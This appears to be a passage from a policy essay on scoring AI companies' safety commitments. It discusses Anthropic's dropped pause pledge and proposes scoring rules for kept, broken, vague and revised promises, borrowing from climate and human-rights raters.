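Companies do pay some attention to raters. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that companies had become more willing to take part. He has an interest in saying so, and he didn't say whether those discussions led to more promises or fewer. Mistral, which came last, responded that the institute's approach penalizes companies that publish their model weights. xAI stopped answering the survey. Disputing or ignoring a rater, as these two companies did, is easier than rewriting a safety policy.

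### The promises that companies added

The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. This is evidence against the idea that scrutiny is steadily driving companies to disclose less.

The clearest updates are from Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Google DeepMind's framework, updated in April 2026, covers manipulation, models that pursue the wrong goals, and risks from models used inside the company. It also adds a lower tier of thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. Meta's latest framework includes loss of control and gives more detail about how it identifies threats, with numerical test results that help decide whether a model is high-risk in cybersecurity. Anthropic updated its separate legal framework in March. When the institute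 collected its evidence, OpenAI and xAI hadn't updated their main frameworks since 2025, though OpenAI had made newer promises in its own legal document.

The laws probably account for many of these additions. A company that has to publish a framework on ten topics can't respond to criticism by leaving some of them out. The additions show that any chilling effect from scorecards has been weaker than the combined pressure from lawmakers, competitors and the companies' own safety staff, but they don't show how companies would respond to raters alone.

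The additions also differ in kind from the cuts. Anthropic added duties to write, publish and share information, and removed a duty to stop. Google DeepMind's and Meta's frameworks became more detailed about which risks they cover, but their pledges to pause became weaker. A scorecard that only counted commitments could show these companies promising more, even though they had removed or weakened the promise that would be hardest to keep.

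### How much was the pause pledge worth?

Premise 4 is that the lost promises would have improved safety or given outsiders useful information. Karnofsky doubts that the pause pledge would have done much directly. He doesn't believe a policy like this would make any leading AI company slow down significantly on its own, and he never saw a voluntary pause as a main goal of these policies. Williams and Freund also thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

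A pledge can be useful even if the company will probably break it. Suppose a company would have a 5% chance of pausing for a dangerous model without a pledge and a 15% chance with one. It would break the pledge 85% of the time, but the pledge would triple the chance of a pause. Williams and Freund give a reason to expect that a pledge would have some effect. They think releasing a model without adequate protections would have attracted far more attention under the old policy, and possibly a response from regulators. They don't expect the same reaction to a Risk Report that admits the risk is unacceptable and explains why the company is going ahead anyway.

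But the pledge also gave Anthropic a reason to decide that its models weren't dangerous. If that had led it to misjudge even one model, the pledge could have failed to cause a pause and also prevented a warning. Outsiders would have thought Anthropic was keeping its promises, without knowing that the condition for pausing had been met. Anthropic's Risk Reports may be more candid now that admitting to high risk no longer commits it to stopping. But Anthropic still writes them itself and has commercial reasons to sound reassuring.

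Karnofsky says Anthropic wouldn't have made its models as resistant to weapons-related misuse without something very much like the old policy. The work involved many teams with other priorities, and a public commitment helped get them to cooperate. He saw no similar effect from the higher safety levels, where the goals were so distant and undefined that the urgency disappeared. He compares this to running, where trying to beat your own record makes you faster than trying to beat the world record does.

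If that's right, premise 4 is true of some lost promises and not others. Anthropic kept its commitment to resist misuse, and losing that would have mattered a lot. Losing a promise of security that nobody knew how to achieve probably mattered less, since it wasn't producing much work. The pledge to pause is harder to judge because its main value would have come in a crisis that hadn't yet happened.

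Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30, 2026, although it had dropped the pledge nine months earlier. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company did this so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

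The pause suggests that Anthropic is still willing to hold models back after dropping the promise. It also makes the old promise look more realistic than its critics claimed, though pausing general release is a much smaller step than the halt to training that the 2023 policy implied. Anthropic had clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate. If no commitment required this pause, Anthropic is equally free to end it, and outsiders would have no agreed way to judge whether it had ended too soon.

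## Scoring rules that count both ambition and breach

Anyone designing a scorecard for AI companies has to decide how much credit to give a company that holds back a model because its safeguards aren't ready, although it never promised to. Should it get as much credit as a company that promised to pause and did? How should it compare with one that promised to pause and kept going, or one that never promised and never paused?

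Take a single practice, such as having outside experts test a model before release. A company either promises it or doesn't, and then either does it or doesn't, so the rater needs four scores:

| | Did it | Didn't do it |
|---|---|---|
| Promised | 1 | −b |
| Didn't promise | d | −s |

A company earns one point for keeping a promise and d points for doing the practice without promising it. It loses b points for breaking a promise and s points for neither promising nor doing the practice. The rater chooses d, b and s.

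### When it pays to promise

Suppose a company will run the tests with probability p, whether or not it promises to. Its expected score is

- p − (1 − p)b if it promises
- pd − (1 − p)s if it doesn't.

The company gains from promising when p(1 − d) is greater than (1 − p)(b − s). If b is greater than s and d is less than 1, this rearranges to

p > (b − s) / ((b − s) + (1 − d))

The company scores 1 for keeping a promise, d for doing the same thing without promising it, −b for breaking a promise, and −s for neither promising nor acting. Promising therefore raises its score by 1 − d if it delivers and lowers it by b − s if it doesn't. When b and d are both 0.5 and s is zero, the possible gain and loss are both half a point, so the company raises its expected score by promising anything it is more than 50% likely to do. If the rater raises s to 0.4, breaking a promise lowers the score by only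 0.1 more than silence does, and the threshold falls to about 17%.

At s = 0.5 the threshold is zero. A company that does not intend to run the tests loses half a point either way, so promising them does not lower its score.

To see the rater's tradeoff, suppose a company could make four promises, which it has a 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% chance of keeping.

| Deduction for silence (s) | Threshold | Promises the company makes | Expected breaches | Share it expects to keep |
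|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 17% | 3 | 1.2 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 4 | 2.1 | 48% |

A higher penalty for silence leads a company to make more promises, but outsiders can rely on each one less. With d at 0.5, a rater who wanted companies to promise only what they were 90% sure of keeping would have to score a breach 4.5 points lower than silence. Few companies would then promise anything difficult.

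The gap between b and s is premise 2's extra penalty for promising and failing. Removing it entirely would let companies make empty promises without consequence, so some of it has to stay. But a rater can balance it with a reward for promising and succeeding, by setting d below 1.

### When a promise changes what the company does

So far we have assumed that p is the same whether or not the company makes a commitment. But a public commitment can lead a company to do work it would otherwise let slip, as Karnofsky says happened with Anthropic's protections against weapons misuse.

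The scoring rule itself can have this effect. With b and d at 0.5 and s at zero, a company that has promised to run the tests scores 1.5 points more if it runs them than if it doesn't (1 rather than −0.5), while a company that hasn't promised scores only 0.5 more. Raising s to 0.4 increases the second difference to 0.9, so a penalty for silence also gives silent companies more reason to run the tests.

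If promising raises the chance of delivery from p to p + e, the threshold for p becomes

(b − s − e(1 + b)) / ((b − s) + (1 − d))

When s is zero, a promise that raises the chance of delivery by ten percentage points is worth making once p reaches 35%, rather than 50%. If the promise raises the chance by twenty points, the threshold is 20%.

This matters most for promises that a company will probably break but that would do a lot of good if it kept them. The earlier pledge, which raises the chance of a pause from 5% to 15%, is an example. The company expects to score −0.275 with the pledge, whether s is 0 or 0.4. Without the pledge, it expects 0.025 if s is 0 and −0.355 if s is 0.4, so making the pledge improves its expected score only when s is 0.4.

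A rater who thinks pledges like this are valuable therefore has a good reason to penalize companies that don't make them. But the rater can't see e, so the same penalty will also lead companies to make pledges that change nothing.

### When the rater misses breaches

All of this assumes the rater finds out what each company did. If the rater discovers only some breaches, the company will multiply b by its chance of getting caught.

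Suppose a company's promises are so vague that outsiders detect only 20% of its breaches, and the rater gives zero when there is no evidence either way. The company then loses an average of 0.1 points for breaking a promise. If it would lose 0.4 points for making no promise, it scores 0.3 points higher on average by making an empty promise than by admitting that it has no plans to run the tests.

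The penalty for silence, s, should therefore stay below the penalty for a breach, b, times the chance of detecting the breach. This constrains AI scorecards because outsiders can't check many of the promises in safety frameworks. So a rater with little access to what happens inside companies can't safely penalize silence much.

### Fifty practices and three companies

Suppose a rater has a list of 50 practices and can see everything that companies do. As in the earlier arithmetic, Company A promised 40 of the practices and did 36 of those, while Company B promised five and did three. Company C promised nothing and did ten. None of the three did anything else on the list.

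| Scoring rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of breaches | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Adherence rate | 90% | 60% | No score |
| Practices done | 72% | 6% | 20% |
| Practices done, minus half a point per breach | 68% | 4% | 20% |
| Four-outcome rule (b = d = 0.5, s = 0) | 68% | 4% | 10% |

Counting breaches ranks C first and A last, although A does more than three times as much as C. The adherence rate correctly ranks A above B, but it can't be calculated for C, which made no promises. B's 60% also doesn't show that B does less than C.

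Counting the practices each company follows is the simplest rule that ranks them by what they do. It ignores broken promises, so a rater might want to deduct half a point for each one. That deduction leaves the ranking unchanged and lowers A's score by only four percentage points.

But A would have scored 72% if it had done the same things without promising any of them. Under this rule d is 1, so the threshold for promising is 100%, and a company can lose points by promising but never gain any. The rule ranks these three companies sensibly, but it gives each of them a reason to stop making promises.

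The last row fixes that by giving only half credit for practices a company didn't promise. If A withdrew its promises, its score would fall from 68% to 36%. C could double its score by promising the ten things it already does.

However, C now looks half as careful as it is. If C tests its models as well as A does, the public is just as safe from those models, so half marks are hard to defend in a safety score. The best defense of the lower credit is that C could stop testing tomorrow without telling anyone or breaking its word. That justifies some reduction, but a rater could reasonably set d at 0.8 instead of 0.5. The company would then need to be 71% sure of keeping a promise before making it.

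The choice of practices also matters, because if the list contained only things that companies had already promised, the industry could lower the standard by promising less. SaferAI's researchers took their criteria from other dangerous industries instead. They also argue in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* that when one developer commits to a measure, others find it harder to call the measure impractical. A rater could therefore list anything that at least one developer already does.

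### How climate and human rights raters treat silence

Raters in other fields have had to deal with silent companies for years, and they have settled on different answers.

CDP sends companies a questionnaire about their environmental impact and grades the responses from D− to A. If a company doesn't respond, or gives too little information to score, CDP marks it "Did not disclose". CDP used to treat such companies more harshly. Portala (2022), in *‘Far Too Many’ Companies Fail to Disclose Environmental Data, CDP Shows*, reported that more than 29,500 firms had received an F, presumably most of them for not answering.

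An investor who averages the grades of the companies in a fund would count an F but may leave out companies marked "Did not disclose". Still, the label has a big advantage over a blank, since CDP applies it only to companies it asked. Readers can therefore tell a company that ignored the request from one that never received it.

However, CDP does little to penalize broken promises. It generally scores only what a company puts in its response, so a newspaper story about a missed target wouldn't change the grade. CDP describes the score as a measure of disclosure and maturity rather than of absolute environmental performance.

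The Corporate Human Rights Benchmark grades large companies in industries such as clothing and mining, and a fifth of the score depends on how a company responds to serious allegations of abuse. Under the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Methodology for the 2026 Corporate Human Rights Benchmark* (2024), companies with no such allegations against them get the average of their scores in the other areas. Full marks would reward companies that had merely avoided getting caught, and zero would penalize them for having no allegations.

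Suppose a company scores 40% in every other area. With no allegations, it gets 40% in this one too, and 40% overall. If it faces an allegation and ignores it, its overall score falls to 32%. If it responds perfectly, its score rises to 52%, higher than if it had never been accused. This is because the benchmark grades the response rather than the allegation, and a perfect response includes evidence that the victims received a remedy and found it satisfactory.

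An AI scorecard could borrow this rule for broken promises. A company with no recorded breaches would get its average from the rest of the scorecard instead of full marks. Company B, with its five vague promises, would gain very little from a clean record, because it does little else to raise that average.

In the benchmark's other areas, companies get one point for each requirement they meet and zero for each they don't. Saying nothing about a requirement therefore scores the same as failing it. But the detailed benchmark covers only 105 companies, chosen because they had done relatively well for their industry. A company that did too badly to be chosen gets only the Alliance's more basic assessment.

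The 2026 round also shows how easily a rater can go back to grading what companies say. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Prioritized application of the CHRB Methodology* (2025) leaves out the areas on responses to allegations and on specific practices, such as preventing child labour. These two areas make up 40% of the full score. The Alliance calls the change temporary and cites "current operational realities". Most of the remaining requirements are for a company to describe or disclose something, and a company can now get full marks without anyone checking whether it has faced a serious allegation.

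### Rating promises and policies separately

Climate Action Tracker, a project of two research organizations, rates countries instead of companies. According to its *CAT rating methodology*, it rates a government's targets and policies separately, on five levels from "Critically insufficient" to "1.5°C Paris Agreement compatible". It then averages the two ratings, and if the result falls between two levels, the government gets the worse one. The project added policies to the rating in 2021 because targets alone didn't show what governments were doing to meet them.

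The tracker compares both with what the Paris Agreement requires, so a government can't get a good rating by setting an easy target and meeting it, as it could under adherence scoring.

The United States shows how the method treats a country without climate targets. When the Trump administration left the Paris Agreement and annulled US climate targets, the tracker lowered the country's overall rating from "Insufficient" to "Critically insufficient". Climate Action Tracker's current country page, *USA*, gives the missing targets the lowest rating and the policies the second lowest. The average falls between the two, so the country gets the lower one overall.

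American policies had also weakened. Climate Action Tracker's *CAT downgrades US to "Critically insufficient"* projects that American emissions in 2030 will be 19% to 30% below their 2005 level, compared with 29% to 39% under the previous administration. With one combined grade, readers couldn't tell how much of the downgrade came from weaker promises and how much from weaker policies. The separate ratings show that the country has no targets but still has policies that will cut emissions somewhat.

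The tracker had faced the same problem during the first American withdrawal. Climate Action Tracker (2020) rated the United States "Critically insufficient" because it was annulling its target, and noted that the target would have earned an "Insufficient". So a government gets a worse rating for withdrawing a weak target than for keeping it. This discourages governments from dropping their targets, but it might also lead a government to keep a target it has no intention of meeting.

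The project treats long-term net zero targets differently. A country without one gets no rating for it, and these targets don't count towards the overall rating. That is sensible, because today's government gives up almost nothing by making a promise about 2050.

One of the tracker's questions uses the four outcomes from the start of this section. The method in Climate Action Tracker (2021) awards up to 25 points for ending public funding of fossil fuels abroad:

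| | Has stopped funding | Still funds |
|---|---|---|
| Has promised to stop | 25 | 8.3 |
| Has not promised | 16.7 | 0 |

A government gets 8.3 points here, a third of the marks, for promising to stop, even if it never does. One that says openly that it will carry on gets no points.

There is a decent reason for this. A government that still funds fossil fuels may have promised to stop by a date that hasn't arrived, and some credit for a promise it hasn't broken seems fair. But that credit should last only until the due date. A scorecard needs a separate outcome for promises that aren't due yet, which the rater should then replace with a full point or a deduction. If a promise has no date, the rater could set one and tell the company in advance.

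### Trivial promises

Under the four-outcome rule, a company gains half a point for promising something it was certain to do anyway. Companies will look for the easiest promises, just as states may choose treaties that require little of them.

A fixed list prevents the worst cases, because a promise that isn't on it, such as one to publish an annual blog post, earns nothing. The rater can also give more weight to the listed practices that matter most. Suppose a company keeps ten minor promises and breaks its promise not to release a model without adequate safeguards. If all eleven count equally and b is 0.5, the company scores 86%. If the promise about safeguards counts ten times as much as each other promise, it scores 25%.

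Companies would respond by lobbying over the weights, and each could plausibly argue that its own strengths matter most. The rater's best reply is to set the weights before collecting evidence and publish how the ranking would change under other reasonable weights. If company A beats company B under all of them, the argument over weights doesn't matter much.

Another option is to require certain practices before a company can reach a given grade, so that it can't make up for missing one with marks on easier questions. CDP does this with what it calls Essential Criteria. But a single wrong judgment can then hold down a company's entire grade. The World Benchmarking Alliance used to have a similar system, but dropped it in 2024 after complaints that its scoring was complicated and hard to reproduce.

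Companies might also claim that a difficult item doesn't apply to them. Wang and colleagues gave the points for marking AI-generated media to companies that made no audio or image models. It is better to remove the item and spread its weight over the other items, as the human rights benchmark does. The rater should decide which items apply, using facts such as what kinds of models the company releases.

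A rater can ask companies whether a promise required them to change anything. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did and whether they would have done it anyway. Companies will exaggerate how much they changed, so a rater should compare their answers with what they were doing before the promise.

### Vague promises

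The human rights benchmark gives no credit for weakly worded policy commitments. A company gets credit for saying it "is committed to respecting" a right, but not for saying it "strives to ensure" respect for that right or "recognises the principles" behind it.

This is easy for a rater to apply, but a company can easily get around it. A lawyer can change "strives to" to "is committed to" without anyone at the company doing anything differently. The change does make the company easier to criticize later, which is some progress. But a firm verb doesn't help much if the rest of the sentence is vague. OpenAI's promise to have "sufficiently minimized" a risk, for example, is vague because of the word "sufficiently."

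A better test is whether the rater can write down in advance what would count as a breach. Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment state its goal and what evidence would be enough to show the company had met it. If two people working separately can't agree on what would break a promise, the rater could treat it as no promise. A company that made a vague promise and did the practice would then get d instead of a full point, so it would gain nothing from the promise.

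The obvious way to game a rule that rewards clear promises is to make one that is precise but undemanding, such as "we will run at least one safety test before each release", because nobody could dispute whether the company had kept it. The rater therefore has to judge strictness as well as clarity, for example by setting "two weeks of testing by outside experts" as the standard and giving no credit for less.

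Capping the score for vague promises can also be unfair. Nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks that safety frameworks cover, and a company that invented a number to satisfy a rater might make its policy worse. It could instead promise a procedure, such as publishing its reasons before release and having a named outsider review them. If disclosing security measures would help a thief, a company could promise to meet a published standard and let an auditor confirm it.

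### Changes to a promise

A company that is about to miss a commitment can delete it first. In the four-outcome table, this moves the company from "promised, didn't do it" to "didn't promise, didn't do it" and reduces its penalty by b − s. If the rater checks only the current text, any company that expects to miss a commitment has an incentive to revise it.

SaferAI's researchers found that several frameworks had become weaker without a clear justification. They point out that outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is adapting to new evidence or lowering its standards without a log of changes and the reasons for them.

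The simplest rule a rater could announce is that a weakened commitment will still count in its original form for another year, with a smaller deduction the more notice the company gives. If s is zero and b is 0.5, a company that dropped a promise on the day it fell due would lose the full half point. With three months' notice it would lose 0.375 points, and with a year's notice it would lose nothing.

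Anthropic's two revisions would get very different scores under this rule. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the month the standard first applied, so it would lose almost the full amount if it hadn't met the old version. It also dropped its implied promise to pause, which it says had not yet been triggered. If the promise would first have required a pause a year or more later, Anthropic would lose nothing for a breach, but it would lose the credit for having the promise, as it should.

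A company's reasons for breaking a promise are harder to grade than whether it gave notice, because almost any company can write a good paragraph about how the science has changed. A rater could reduce the deduction only for reasons that outsiders can check, such as a published test result or an independent report that the promised measure isn't currently possible. "Increased competition" may well be true, but every company could cite it every year. The reduction should be small, because writing a persuasive explanation is much easier than keeping a promise.

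Companies could also hide a weaker promise in a long rewrite that adds many new ones, or give notice that every promise is under review. The rater should compare the old and new texts practice by practice and ignore notices that don't say what will change and when.

Some promises can weaken without being revised. SaferAI found that several companies measure acceptable risk relative to their competitors, so if the whole industry became more reckless, each company could do the same and still follow its framework. The best response is to score such a promise as though its exception already applied. "We will pause unless a competitor is ahead" would then earn credit only for what the company promises to do when one is.

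All of these rules have the drawback that Karnofsky described, which is that companies that expect to be penalized for every revision will promise less to begin with. That is a good argument for penalizing an early, open revision less than a breach, and for not penalizing a company that replaces one measure with another that protects people equally well, but it doesn't justify letting companies revise without penalty on the day before a deadline.

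### Breaches that companies report themselves

A company that discovers it has broken a promise can report it or hope that nobody finds out. If the scoring rule deducts the same amount either way, the company does better by keeping quiet. The few companies that got bad press for missing their 2020 climate targets had all admitted the misses in their own reports.

A scoring rule can encourage companies to report their own breaches by reducing the penalty for those they report, but the discount has to exceed the chance a company sees of not getting caught. If a breach carries a 0.5-point penalty and a company thinks it has a 20% chance of getting caught, it expects to lose 0.1 points by hiding the breach. It will report the breach only if the penalty for doing so is below 0.1 points, a discount of more than 80%. A 50% discount works only on companies that think they have more than a 50% chance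 of getting caught, and outsiders would probably have found their breaches anyway.

A discount that large would leave only a very small penalty for breaking promises. With d at 0.5 and s at zero, a company that planned to confess to every failure would gain from making any promise it was more than 17% likely to keep.

It is safer to deduct more for hidden breaches instead. If the deduction for a reported breach stays at 0.5 points and a hidden breach has a 20% chance of being caught, the deduction for a hidden one has to be more than 2.5 points. This gives the company a reason to report breaches without reducing the penalty for breaking a promise. But a rater would need good evidence that the company knew about the breach and hid it, since 2.5 points would be a very harsh penalty for an honest mistake.

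The human rights benchmark instead counts only allegations from outside sources in its section on serious allegations, so a company's own report of harm doesn't trigger that section. The company can earn points elsewhere by describing how it compensated the victims and what it changed to prevent similar harm.

A company that has found no harm can earn the same points by describing what it would do if it found some, so it has little reason to look. An AI company could similarly avoid reporting breaches by never checking whether it had followed its framework. A rater should therefore reward companies for checking, and give no credit for a clean record unless the company can show how it looked for breaches.

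Companies might also confess to small failures to seem candid about everything, or publish a breach just before a newspaper does. In the experiments on hypocrites, admitting to an unrelated wrong didn't help, and a rater should likewise give credit for an admission only toward the breach it describes. The company should get that credit only if it admitted the breach before outsiders asked and says what it has changed. A company that reports the same failure every year should stop getting credit.

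A company should also be able to dispute a breach. Under the human rights benchmark, a company doesn't have to show that it provided a remedy if it gives detailed evidence that the alleged harm didn't happen or that the company wasn't linked to those responsible. It still has to answer the allegation in public. This rule would have suited the dispute over Google's missing model card, in which Google denied the breach but didn't answer a question about government testing.

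### One score or several

Many of these problems come from combining different measures into one number. A rater could instead publish three separate scores for how much a company has promised, how much of that it has done, and how many of the listed practices it follows.

| | Practices promised | Promises kept | Practices done |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| B | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| C | 0% | No promises | 20% |

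The separate scores show that A is ambitious and reliable, that B promises little and doesn't do even that, and that C does more than it promises. The rater doesn't have to decide how many kept promises make up for a broken one. The Transition Pathway Initiative, which assesses companies for investors, also scores how a company manages climate risk separately from its emissions.

The drawback is that companies will quote whichever number suits them. B would advertise that it keeps most of its promises, and a company that made one easy promise and kept it could advertise a score of 100%. A rater can make this harder by always publishing the number of promises alongside the share kept, as in "3 of 5 kept, out of 50 practices".

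Journalists and investors will still want a ranking, and if the rater doesn't provide one, someone else will average the columns. That would be a mistake, because a company that promised all 50 practices and did none of them would average 50% (100% for promises and 0% for practices), while C would average 10%.

If there has to be a single ranking, it should be based on the practices each company has carried out. Company A still comes first, and no company can improve its rank by making empty promises or protect it by making none. Promises would need a separate column, so that companies could still compete on ambition and readers could see which ones had broken their word.

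Even a ranking of practices doesn't measure harm. The Future of Life Institute describes an interview in which Anthropic's chief executive was pressed about the company's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he didn't know how the military had used the company's model, but that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision. If he was right, a rater who checked only whether Anthropic had kept its promises would have found no breach.
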